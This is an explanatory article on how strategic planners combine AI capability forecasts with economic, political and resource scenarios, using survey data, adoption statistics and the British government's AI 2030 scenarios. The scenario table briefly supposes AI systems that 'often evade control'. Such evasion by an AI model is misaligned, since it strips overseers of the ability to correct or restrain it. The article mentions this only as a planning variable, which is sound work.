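# Combining AI technology forecasts with economic, political and resource scenarios in strategic planning

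## What do technology forecasts and scenarios each tell a planner?

In strategic planning for artificial intelligence (AI), technology forecasters estimate what AI systems will be able to do and when. Scenario planners describe several futures in which an organisation may have to act, each with its own economy, politics and supply of chips, electricity and money. A ministry or company planning around AI needs both, since a plan based on an accurate technology forecast can still fail because of a recession or an export ban. People judge a forecast by whether it comes true and a scenario by whether it leads to a better plan.

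A decision is strategic when it is costly to reverse, takes years to pay off, and depends on things the decider does not control. A firm that subscribes to an AI model can cancel next month, but one that builds a data centre sinks its money into a building and a grid connection, waits years to earn it back, and cannot control electricity prices or trade policy on chips. In *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell*, Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani (2005) argue that most major investments in the energy business are irreversible, so a company that commits gives up the chance to wait for information that might have changed its mind. Waiting also has drawbacks, and in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) describe the tension between staging an investment to stay flexible and moving early to pre-empt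 rivals.

### Ways of forecasting AI technology

A technology forecast covers only what AI systems will be able to do by some date, and may or may not include probabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked, distinguishes when a capability first exists from when it is deployed in products and when it measurably affects society. So someone who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

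*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) divides forecasting methods into statistical ones, which use data, and judgmental ones, which use people's opinions. It places scenario analysis in neither class.

The most common statistical method is trend extrapolation, which fits a curve to past measurements and extends it. Its best-known success in AI is a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards and correctly projected that a program would pass Garry Kasparov's level in 1997. The most watched curve today comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It tracks the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long a human professional would need. According to Sarma and colleagues, that length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 and stood at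 nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. Three more doublings would bring it to about forty hours, a full working week. That would happen around September 2027 if the length doubled every seven months, or by the end of 2026 if it doubled every four. The forecast therefore depends heavily on which past period the forecaster extends, and most employers would require a success rate well above 50%. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 working paper, cites tentative extrapolations that put the automation of months-long AI research projects at mid-2028.

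Some forecasters build a model around the trend. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report forecast when available computing power would match estimates derived from the human brain, with a median date of about 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that analysts who put newer trend data into such models get central estimates nearer 2030, and that modest changes in the biological assumptions can move the date by decades.

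Expert surveys ask many researchers the same question separately. The research group AI Impacts has run them since 2016 and published its fourth in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main results. The 1,580 respondents put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2042. Respondents in 2023 had said 2047. When asked about the automation of every occupation, however, the latest respondents gave a 50% date of 2098, and AI Impacts has no clear explanation for the 56-year gap. Only about one in ten of the researchers invited replied, and staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented. A planner can learn something from the direction in which these answers have moved, but the year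 itself deserves much less trust.

Structured judgment uses a set procedure to collect and refine expert opinions. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of their peers' answers and reasons, and revise over several rounds. Anonymity lets them change their minds without deferring to the most senior person. Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland ran a three-round Delphi in late 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. The panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The questions concerned harm, so the result is only partly a forecast of technology. It also depends on the definition of catastrophe, which either $100 billion in losses or a million deaths would meet. The first is a far lower threshold.

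Prediction markets and forecasting platforms reward people for being right. In a market, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. The platform Metaculus scores its forecasters and pools their answers. Its median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues consider the definition it uses easier to satisfy than many others. Forecasting tournaments ask all entrants the same questions and score their answers. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results appeared in a journal in 2025, people with excellent records on short-term questions argued with subject experts for months about the dangers of AI and other technologies. The two groups still disagreed widely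 about AI. Nobody has a track record of forecasting unprecedented events decades away, and people who forecast next year's elections well may not do as well on such events.

### One date or a map of linked dates

Most of these forecasts attach a date to one milestone. A technology map is a network of future AI technologies that shows which ones depend on others, usually with a probability distribution over dates for each technology. Forecasters use these maps because a distant technology is hard to date directly, but the components it needs may be close enough to estimate. Judgmental distillation mapping, a method from 2019, produces such maps from data, expert judgment and scenarios.

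Take an invented map with three technologies. A reliable coding agent arrives in 2027 or 2029, with equal chances. A system that can plan experiments arrives in 2028 or 2031, again with equal chances and independently of the coding agent. An automated researcher needs both and takes one further year to assemble. That gives four equally likely cases:

| Coding agent | Experiment planner | Automated researcher |
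|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| 2027 | 2031 | 2032 |
| 2029 | 2028 | 2030 |
| 2029 | 2031 | 2032 |

A forecaster who reports only the milestone would give a 50% chance of an automated researcher by 2030. If the coding agent arrives early, in 2027, that chance stays at 50%. But if the experiment planner arrives in 2028, the chance rises to 100%, and if it is delayed until 2031, the chance falls to zero. A strategic planner who has the map therefore knows to watch the experiment planner rather than the coding agent.

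The example treats the two components as independent for simplicity. A chip shortage would probably delay both, and then the four rows would no longer be equally likely. Many of the links in real maps also come from expert judgment, so the maps share the weaknesses of the surveys and panels used to build them.

### Forecasts that begin with "if"

A conditional forecast gives the probability or value of something, assuming that something else is true. Suppose a commuter has an 80% chance of being late tomorrow if train drivers strike and a 10% chance if they work. If the chance of a strike is 25%, the overall chance of being late is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 10%, or 27.5%. The overall figure is of little use to the commuter by itself. The two conditional figures show how much a strike would change the chance of being late, and they remain valid when the odds of a strike change.

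Many AI forecasts are already conditional. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on AI Impacts' 2023 survey, assumes that science continues undisrupted, so its dates do not account for a major war or a collapse in research funding. The Delphi panel answered under two explicit conditions, and the number of risks that passed the 10% mark fell from 18 with no new intervention to five with cost-effective precautions, as GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports. Sarma and colleagues want more forecasts in this form, because an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance still does not know whether the government could change that chance.

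The probability of an outcome given a condition can differ from its probability if someone deliberately brings that condition about. For example, governments might adopt strict AI rules mostly after a serious accident. Strict rules would then tend to occur alongside dangerous systems, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the rules cause the danger. Whoever writes a conditional forecasting question therefore has to state whether the condition simply turns out to hold or someone brings it about.

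### What a scenario is

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go. Planners usually write a small set of contrasting scenarios and use them to test plans. Cornelius and colleagues write that scenarios are "not projections, predictions, or preferences". They also exclude running the same forecast twice with different inputs, such as oil at $20 and oil at $40 a barrel, although this is often presented as scenario work. A scenario has to explain how the world reaches a particular future and what else is true when it does, so two arrival dates for the same AI system would not count as two scenarios either.

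A hospital group that wants to replace some of its radiologists with AI might consider two scenarios. In one, a trade dispute cuts off advanced chips, computing prices double, suppliers ration their services, and the hospitals find that the radiologists they let go have retired. In the other, the AI systems are cheap and excellent, but a court holds hospitals liable for every unsupervised diagnosis. The managers test their plan against each scenario to find where it fails. This is worth doing even if neither scenario comes true, and the AI could be equally capable in both.

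Many scenario writers refuse to attach probabilities to their stories. Pierre Wack, who helped to found scenario planning at the oil company Shell, observed that forecasts tend to fail when people need them most, at the major shifts that make whole strategies obsolete. A manager who sees 60% beside one scenario is likely to plan for that one and ignore the others, which scenario planning is meant to prevent. Detail makes a story useful for testing a plan, but each added detail also makes the story less likely. If a narrative has ten steps, each 80% likely given the steps before it, the whole has a probability of about 11%. Sarma and colleagues point out that military planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is.

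Planners who decline to assign probabilities to scenarios still have to weigh one future against another. If a foundation can afford only one of two precautions, its choice implies some view of the odds, even if nobody writes it down. Planners can often avoid estimating exact odds by calculating a break-even probability. If a precaution costs $10 million and would prevent a loss of $200 million in one scenario, with no benefit in the others, it pays for itself on average whenever that scenario is more than 5% likely. The board then has to judge only whether the chance is above or below 5%, which is much easier than deciding whether it is 12% or 17%. Some schools of scenario planning do use probabilities throughout, so the disagreement is about whether, in practice, rough numbers clarify a choice more than they narrow planners' attention.

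*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, combines a forecast with scenarios. It gives a detailed, dated account of progress from present systems to automated AI research, then branches into two endings, "race" and "slowdown". Both endings follow from the same timeline, so a planner can compare two responses to rapid progress, but neither covers progress that is slow from the start.

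### Origins

Both traditions go back to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US military. RAND staff developed the Delphi method, and SRI's *Scenario planning* notes that most accounts credit the strategist Herman Kahn, also at RAND, with originating scenario planning. According to the encyclopedia article *Scenario planning*, Gaston Berger founded the Centre d'Etudes Prospectives in France at about the same time and developed *La Prospective*, in which planners describe a desirable future and use it to guide public policy. Shell brought scenarios into business. Its planners wrote six in 1972, including one in which a disruption of oil supply led to a rise in prices, and the Arab oil embargo of October 1973 established the method's reputation. Cornelius and colleagues, two of whom worked for Shell, concede that later scenarios underestimated China's rise and the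 new scale of global terrorism. *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) sorts the resulting methods into three main schools. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) counts more than two dozen techniques and says that, unfortunately, most practitioners know only Shell's. AI researchers had polled one another about the future since the field's founding conference at Dartmouth, but systematic work increased from about 2016, when AI Impacts began its surveys and Miles Brundage proposed ways to model AI progress. Trend studies of computing power followed in 2018, and methods that combine forecasts with scenarios in 2019. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used a Delphi to set research priorities for the young field, inviting 32 experts, of whom 15 took part.

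## Why is a technology forecast not enough for a strategic decision?

Even a planner who knew exactly what AI systems will be able to do in 2029 would not know how many organisations will use them, whether that use will raise output or profits, who will control the systems, or what governments will allow. Each of these depends only partly on the technology, and in 2026 they have changed at very different speeds.

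Past delays between adopting a technology and gaining productivity from it are a poor guide to the delay for AI, so a planner has to look at current evidence. Electricity is the usual example of a long delay. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after firms began to adopt electric power. They also point out that suppliers can deliver software over the internet almost at once, and that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

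### Capability and deployment

About 18% of American businesses used AI at the end of 2025, and 22% did by the end of July 2026, according to U.S. Census Bureau survey data in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026). Over those seven months, the task length that METR tracks would have doubled at its long-run pace, and more than tripled at a doubling every four months. The comparison is loose because a share of firms cannot exceed 100%, while task length can keep growing. Still, a planner who expected adoption to grow as fast as capability would have greatly overestimated it.

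A technology forecast is not enough partly because many firms see no use for AI, and a better model does not by itself change their minds. Most non-adopters say that AI does not apply to their operations, according to *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026). Adoption also varies by firm size and sector. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports a rate of 37% among firms with 250 or more employees and below 20% among those with four or fewer. The rate is nearly 40% in the information sector and about 14% in retail. Two companies that sell to different kinds of firm could therefore agree on every date in a technology forecast and still need quite different forecasts of their customers' behaviour.

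Many firms that use AI make only limited use of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 Census Bureau working paper, finds that 57% of adopters use it in three or fewer business functions. In a February survey that Tran describes, about half of the firms using AI did not appear to use it for any specified task.

AI adoption figures also depend on what a survey counts. TechInformed summarises a Federal Reserve note that compares three surveys from about the end of 2025. The Census figure was 18% of firms using AI. The other figures were 41% of workers using generative AI for work and 78% of the labour force working at firms that had adopted AI. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services", but it now asks about any business function, so its older and newer figures can't be joined into one trend.

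Over short periods, firms' own plans have been a better guide to AI adoption than any technology forecast could be. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), around 9% of firms at the beginning of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and adoption had matched that figure by the end of June. In the winter of 2025–26, firms' answers implied 22% adoption within six months, and the July survey found the same figure. But planning a power station or a retraining programme requires a forecast for many years, and firms do not plan their AI use that far ahead.

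### Deployment and economic effect

Software development is the best place to see what happens after people adopt AI, because developers leave a public record of each stage of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier, so that the comparison group would contain few people who were quietly using AI already. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. These are the estimated effects of using all three:

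| Stage of work | Activity after adoption, as a multiple of what it would have been |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

The gains shrink at every stage. Demirer and colleagues think this happens because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to ship. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's work and the human effort that follows, which is far enough below 1 that more of one is not much use without more of the other.

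A simplified version of their model shows how strong the effect is. Let A be the amount of AI-produced work and H the amount of human effort, give them equal weight, and start both at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

Y = (0.5 × A⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. If A grows without limit, output rises by only 26%. But if AI takes over the human stage as well, so that A and H both double, output doubles. The size of the economic effect therefore depends on whether AI can do the remaining human work, and on whether firms let it.

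The study is observational, so some of the measured effect may come from developers adopting a new tool just as a busy project begins. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching developers on their previous 12 weeks of activity and by running the same test on coding tools without AI. The number of new applications has risen in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new applications in the first three months after release has not risen in any of the four. Their data leave out software that companies write for themselves, which may account for some of the missing output. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, 32% said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it in-house with AI agents.

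That survey, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), also shows that AI deployment can grow without more organisations reporting profit from it. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet only 37% of all respondents attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax to AI, about the same as the year before. These figures cover different groups, so subtracting one from the other would be wrong. The 37% figure also doesn't capture growth in AI-related earnings at organisations that already had some. However, the share of respondents reporting a large effect, at least 5% of earnings, was also flat at about 6%.

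@IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese news report, covers a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. AI was in use at 69% of the firms, but 89% of the firms reported that it had no effect on their productivity from 2023 to 2025. The executives expected an average productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three years. Much of the 2023 to 2025 period came before the more capable agents, so the reported results are weak evidence of what those agents will do. Better technology forecasts would not remove the uncertainty about productivity either, since it also depends on how firms use the systems.

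### Control and permission

A planner could know how widely firms will use AI and what they will gain, and still not know who will decide how the systems are run. Sarma and colleagues note that a company may develop a system with human-level abilities but keep it from wide use for legal, regulatory or strategic reasons. A tax authority that plans to process returns with a foreign company's model depends on the company to keep selling it, the company's home government to allow the sale, and domestic courts to accept decisions that no official made.

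Getting permission to use a technology can also add years to its adoption. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed how long AI would take to cure diseases once it could find the cures. Someone has to make each drug, test it in patients, get it approved by regulators and deliver it. The COVID-19 vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone, he said, and health workers are still trying to eradicate polio decades after the vaccine appeared. Amodei expects AI to shorten this process considerably but not to eliminate the delay.

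Control may also shift for purely commercial reasons. *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic rented a whole data centre from a company run by Elon Musk, a competitor who had called it "misanthropic and evil". Because it had misjudged demand, Anthropic came to rely partly on a rival for the computers that run its models.

### Buying computing capacity before the revenue arrives

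An AI company has to reserve data centres one to two years before it uses them. In the same interview, Amodei explained why this is difficult. He put the chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%, and had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that it would come in one to three years. He was less sure how long trillions of dollars in revenue would take to follow. He thought it might take one or two years, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long.

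Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. If that continued from $10 billion at the start of 2026, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and the company could in principle commit to spending $1 trillion a year on computing from that date. Amodei said that revenue of even $800 billion would then bankrupt it. The sums for his other cases look like this:

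| Revenue growth from the start of 2026 | Annualised revenue, end of 2027 | Shortfall against $1 trillion of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold each year | $1 trillion | None |
| Tenfold each year, but one year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |
| Fivefold each year | $250 billion | $750 billion |

A one-year error is small in technology forecasting, where surveys differ by decades, but here it would destroy the company. Amodei therefore bought less than his own technology forecast seemed to call for. He said the amount would suit strong growth but would not cover a full tenfold increase each year, and he guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported his remarks in mid-February.

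Growth sped up instead. At a conference in May, Amodei said that Anthropic had tried to plan for tenfold yearly growth and had seen eightyfold, VentureBeat reports. The eightyfold figure is an annualised rate for the first quarter, though the headline on Quiroz-Gutierrez's article wrongly gives it as the growth in that quarter. This rate means roughly threefold growth in three months, which fits a rise in annualised revenue from about $10 billion to about $30 billion. Tenfold yearly growth would have meant a factor of 1.8 over the same three months. Demand was therefore about 1.7 times what the company had planned for, enough to leave it short of computing capacity. Customers complained about strict usage limits, and Anthropic rented Musk's data centre, with 220,000 chips and 300 megawatts of power, to ease the limits.

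The outcome does not show that Amodei should have bought far more. Anthropic lost some customers and some independence by buying too little, but buying too much could have bankrupted it. He gave Patel deliberately simplified figures in which $50 billion of computing for customers supports $150 billion of revenue. On those figures, the company loses $2 of profit for each dollar of computing it lacks when customers want it, and wastes $1 for each dollar of computing they don't need. Under the standard rule for stocking goods before demand is known, it should then buy until the chance of running short falls to one in three. The possibility of bankruptcy is a reason to stop sooner. Either way, the buyer needs a probability distribution for demand in a particular year, which a forecast of what the models can do does not provide.

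The adoption figures would not have helped much either. In November 2025 Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used Census data to call demand for AI "surprisingly flimsy". Within six months Anthropic could not serve all its customers. The Census counts a firm once whether it spends $20 a month or $20 million, so a small rise in the number of firms using AI can hide a very large rise in use. The share of firms using AI can help a planner estimate how many workers need basic training, but a planner buying computing capacity needs to know how much the heaviest users will spend.

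### The case for putting technology first

Everything so far assumes that people remain the slow part of the process. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, centres its forecasts on the automation of AI research, which on this view could make that assumption false. Once AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI, each generation helps to build the next one sooner. Sarma and colleagues describe a model by Tom Davidson in which it may take a few years rather than decades to get from AI that slightly speeds up research to AI that can fully replace human researchers, because even partial automation speeds up further progress.

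Such systems could also speed up their own adoption, as Patel argued to Amodei. Companies pay about $50 trillion a year in wages, he said, even though hiring is slow and risky. An AI worker could read all of a company's files in minutes, and a manager who liked one could hire a thousand identical copies. If a bank or drug company refused to use them, the AI systems could start competing companies, or their owner could use them for AI research. By this argument, the GitHub results describe a passing stage, because human reviewers would no longer hold back releases once AI systems could do the reviewing.

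If this is right, a planner most needs to know when AI will automate AI research, because many other estimates will then go out of date. How much warning planners have also matters a great deal. In RAND's 2024 exercises, participants' policy recommendations changed dramatically with how much time they thought they had. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise any assumption of slow progress if AI comes to do more than half of AI research. They also warn that annual reviews would be too infrequent if change came in the late 2020s.

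This is a serious argument, and the evidence from 2026 cannot refute it, since that evidence comes from systems that still need a lot of human help. But even if the argument is correct, knowing the date would not be enough to make a strategic decision. In *AI 2027* itself, the ending depends on choices by people and governments. Amodei, who expects very capable AI within a few years, also doubted that spending $1 trillion a year on computing would produce much better research than spending $300 billion. He said the world could not produce $10 trillion of computing by mid-2027.

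### The case for diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. As the technology publisher O'Reilly summarises it, even true AGI would take decades to spread through the economy, because organisations would still have to pay for integration, retrain staff, satisfy regulators and make the systems secure. Some of these obstacles would remain even with better models. For instance, better software may not help a court decide any faster who is liable for a mistake.

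The Census and McKinsey figures fit this view well, but Anthropic's growth is harder to reconcile with it. Amodei takes a position in between, that capability is growing very fast and adoption is following fast but not instantly. He says large companies adopt his firm's coding agent sooner than they usually adopt new technology, but many months later than start-ups, because their lawyers and security staff have to approve it and managers have to explain it to thousands of developers. He has a commercial interest in claiming that customers will come, but he can also base his judgment on his firm's orders.

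The two views lead to quite different plans. Someone who thinks technical progress sets the pace of change would prepare for rapid change before it shows in the economy, and would be wary of a ten-year training programme for work that AI might take over in three. Someone who thinks diffusion sets the pace would commit money in stages and monitor how much human checking deployed systems still need. O'Reilly adds that if AI is a normal technology, much of today's spending on data centres may resemble the overbuilding of fibre-optic cable in 1999, most of which investors had to write off. It advises companies not to build products that make money only while investors subsidise the price of AI.

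Yet both sides could learn from whether AI is taking over the reviewing, integration and approval that people now do. If machines take over that work within a year or two of becoming able to do it, a planner can learn most of what she needs about timing from the date they become capable, but that date is much less useful if people keep doing the work for other reasons. The importance of any delay also depends on the decision. Two years between capability and revenue could bankrupt a company that has bought its computing in advance, but would hardly affect a school system planning for children who will start work in the 2040s. Sarma and colleagues recommend tying safety and security measures to what AI systems can do, because a dangerous capability can cause harm before it is in wide use. They recommend that labour policy follow measured changes in jobs and productivity.

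## How do scenario methods add economic, political, social and resource factors?

Scenario planners add these factors by deciding which ones matter to a decision, how each might turn out, and which outcomes could occur together. In intuitive logics, a group discusses what drives events and writes a few stories. In trend-impact and cross-impact analysis, analysts start with numerical estimates and adjust them for events that would change them. In morphological analysis, planners list every combination of outcomes and remove those whose parts contradict each other. The British government combined group discussion with morphological analysis to write its scenarios for AI in 2030.

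### Intuitive logics

Intuitive logics is the method that Shell made famous. It starts from a decision, not a technology. Suppose a regional bank must choose between building its own computing centre for AI and renting capacity from an American company for ten years. Its planners would take four steps:

1. They list the driving forces, meaning anything outside the bank's control that could affect the choice. The list might include progress in AI, interest rates, electricity prices, trade policy, privacy law, customers' trust in automated advice, office rents and the ageing of the local population.
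2. They rank each force by its importance to the decision and by how uncertain it is. Ageing is important but predictable, so it appears in every scenario in the same form. Office rents are uncertain but hardly matter, so the planners drop them. The forces that are both important and very uncertain are the critical uncertainties.
3. They choose two critical uncertainties as axes and describe both ends of each. The bank might choose its access to foreign AI models, open or restricted, and its customers' trust, high or low. Crossing the axes gives four combinations.
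4. They write a narrative for each combination, explaining how the world gets there from the present and why people and governments act as they do.

With two axes, the bank gets four scenarios but can vary only two factors. If one of them is AI progress, the bank can vary only one economic or political factor. If it leaves AI progress out, all four scenarios assume the same technology, and the bank learns nothing about how a slowdown in AI progress would affect it. It could write four scenarios for slow progress and four for fast, but few boards will read all eight.

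The axes also have to be independent. If a government restricts foreign models because of a fraud scandal, the same scandal will probably destroy customers' trust, so a scenario with restricted access and high trust becomes hard to believe. The results also depend heavily on who attends, because a team of software engineers may never list trade policy, and no later step would add it.

### Adjusting trends and probabilities for events

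In trend-impact analysis, the analyst extends a trend and then estimates how particular events would push it off course. Suppose the trend puts AI use at 40% of a country's firms in 2030. A court ruling that makes firms liable for AI mistakes has a 30% chance and would lower that share by 10 percentage points. A subsidy for small firms has a 20% chance and would raise it by 5 points. The adjusted forecast is

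40 − (0.3 × 10) + (0.2 × 5) = 38%

The possible outcomes vary widely around this average. If the events are independent, there is a 56% chance that neither happens and the share stays at 40%, and a 24% chance that the ruling comes without the subsidy and the share falls to 30%. A full analysis also includes how many years pass before each effect begins, peaks and settles, so that it adjusts the whole curve and not just the value in one year.

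Events often affect one another, and analysts use cross-impact analysis to account for this. They begin with a probability for each event and then ask experts how it would change if another event happened. Suppose experts give a ban on chip exports a 20% chance over the next three years and a recession a 25% chance. They also think a ban would raise the chance of a recession to 40%. Those three answers determine the probability of every combination:

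| | Recession | No recession | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export ban | 8% | 12% | 20% |
| No export ban | 17% | 63% | 80% |
| Total | 25% | 75% | 100% |

If the events were independent, the chance of both would be 5%, so a planner who forecast them separately would underestimate the chance of the worst combination by more than a third. The table also helps to catch inconsistent answers. In it, the chance of an export ban, given a recession, is 8 ÷ 25, or 32%. An expert who thinks a recession would make a ban less likely has to change one of the earlier answers.

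With more events, the analyst runs a simulation. The computer picks an event, determines at random whether it happens, adjusts the probabilities of the others and moves on to the next. After thousands of runs, the most common combinations become candidates for scenarios. The drawback is that ten events require 90 judgments about how one event affects another, and even those don't cover cases where two events together have an effect that neither has alone.

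### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis lets planners use more than two axes and requires no probabilities. Planners choose several critical uncertainties, define the possible outcomes of each, and form every combination. They then check which pairs of outcomes can occur together. If mass job losses cannot occur when hardly any firm uses AI, they discard every combination that contains both. From the rest, they pick a few that differ widely.

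Judging outcomes in pairs keeps the work manageable. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations and 40 pairs of outcomes to judge. Each pair appears in eight of the combinations, so one mistaken judgment can remove a quarter of the possible futures. The planners may never notice, because they don't write scenarios for the combinations they rule out.

### The British government's scenarios

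The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) grew out of work for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The office, which advises British ministers on science, consulted more than 70 experts and chose five critical uncertainties: what AI systems can do, who controls them and who can use them, how safe they are, how much people use them, and how far countries cooperate.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates that work and explains how the original team chose its scenarios. Taking two extremes for each of five uncertainties gave 32 combinations. The team checked whether each pair of outcomes was compatible and kept 13 combinations. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, not necessarily the most probable. Ruling out one pair of outcomes removes at most eight combinations, so the team must have ruled out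 at least three pairs to eliminate 19.

For the 2026 update, the office worked with the AI Security Institute and the technology ministry. They made labour displacement a sixth uncertainty, because how widely firms use AI and what it does to jobs are different questions. They also moved limits on computing power and data into the capability uncertainty. Each uncertainty now has a five-point scale:

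| Critical uncertainty | Score of 1 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Systems automate many digital tasks but struggle with long, open-ended ones | Systems outperform experts at nearly all cognitive work |
| Distribution and model access | A few companies and countries monopolise the best systems | Many compete, and everyone can afford the best systems |
| Security | Systems often evade control, and misuse is severe and widespread | Systems act as intended, and misuse is rarer and milder |
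| Adoption | Regular use, but mainly for certain tasks and with little autonomy | Use throughout the economy, with wide autonomy |
| Labour displacement | AI mainly helps workers and creates many new roles | AI mainly replaces workers and creates fewer new roles |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry, conflict and disrupted supply chains | Shared standards and fairly stable supply chains |

The ends of the scales mark what the office considers plausible by 2030. Even a score of 1 means systems substantially better than those of 2026 on the capability scale, and widespread use on the adoption scale. The office describes five of the 15,625 combinations that six five-point scales allow. Four have a clear predecessor in the 2023 set, and Augmented Growth is new.

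| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress by 2030 | Slowed | Slowed | Continued | Continued | Accelerated |
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and model access | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

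(An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for distribution, but its narrative gives a 3.)

The top row of the table contains three capability trajectories, which are assumed courses of AI progress that other forecasts or scenarios can build on. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks and still needs occasional human help. If progress continues, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can do most of a remote worker's job. If progress accelerates, automated AI research produces systems that outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and can pursue goals over any length of time. An annex describes the trajectories separately, so a department can use them without the five stories.

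The middle trajectory may be more cautious than its label suggests. The office cites METR's estimate that by February 2026 AI could complete software tasks of about 12 hours half the time. If that length doubled every seven months, a rate the office also cites, it would reach a working month, or about 170 hours, around May 2028. In the middle trajectory, AI systems handle tasks of a month or longer by 2029 or 2030. Part of the difference is reasonable, because METR's estimate is for a 50% success rate in one field, while the scenarios describe systems that rarely make mistakes across most office work. The office also warns that no single benchmark determines its trajectories.

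The consistency tests also involve judgment. The office publishes notes on which outcomes go together, but most describe tendencies with exceptions. For example, it expects security to require international agreement, because companies in many countries develop the technology. Yet the Transformation Economy scenario combines a 4 for security with a 1 for cooperation. A stricter team might have rejected that combination and so excluded the scenario that matters most for employment policy.

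### The same AI in two economies

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score and almost identical descriptions of what AI can do. They differ by four points on cooperation, two each on labour displacement and distribution, and one each on security and adoption. Any difference between their economies must therefore come mainly from factors other than AI's capabilities.

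In the Augmented Growth scenario, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. A technology forecaster would count the shortage as an obstacle, but here it protects jobs. Firms use AI to produce more and mostly keep their staff, and real wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s. In Transformation Economy, computing is so cheap that an AI system costs much less than an employee, which contributes to job losses. Two American companies supply most users, and much of the profit leaves Britain. Unemployed people spend less, which cancels almost all the growth that AI would otherwise bring.

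Suppose the British government plans to spend £600 million training 100,000 displaced office workers to supervise AI systems. The two scenarios would affect the plan in these ways:

| | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for AI supervisors | Grows with new work in AI integration and oversight | Weak, because AI systems complete whole projects and people override them less and less |
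| Prospects of displaced workers | Unemployment stays stable overall | Only half find new work, often at lower pay |
| Where other new jobs appear | Expanding AI firms, with more demand for hospitality and construction | Work that needs manual skill, physical presence or human contact |
| Pressure on public money | Less, with rising wages and stable unemployment | Severe, with falling income tax and rising welfare costs |
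| Foreign AI suppliers | Several American companies, and allies with common safety standards | Two dominant American companies, with access that may depend on diplomacy |

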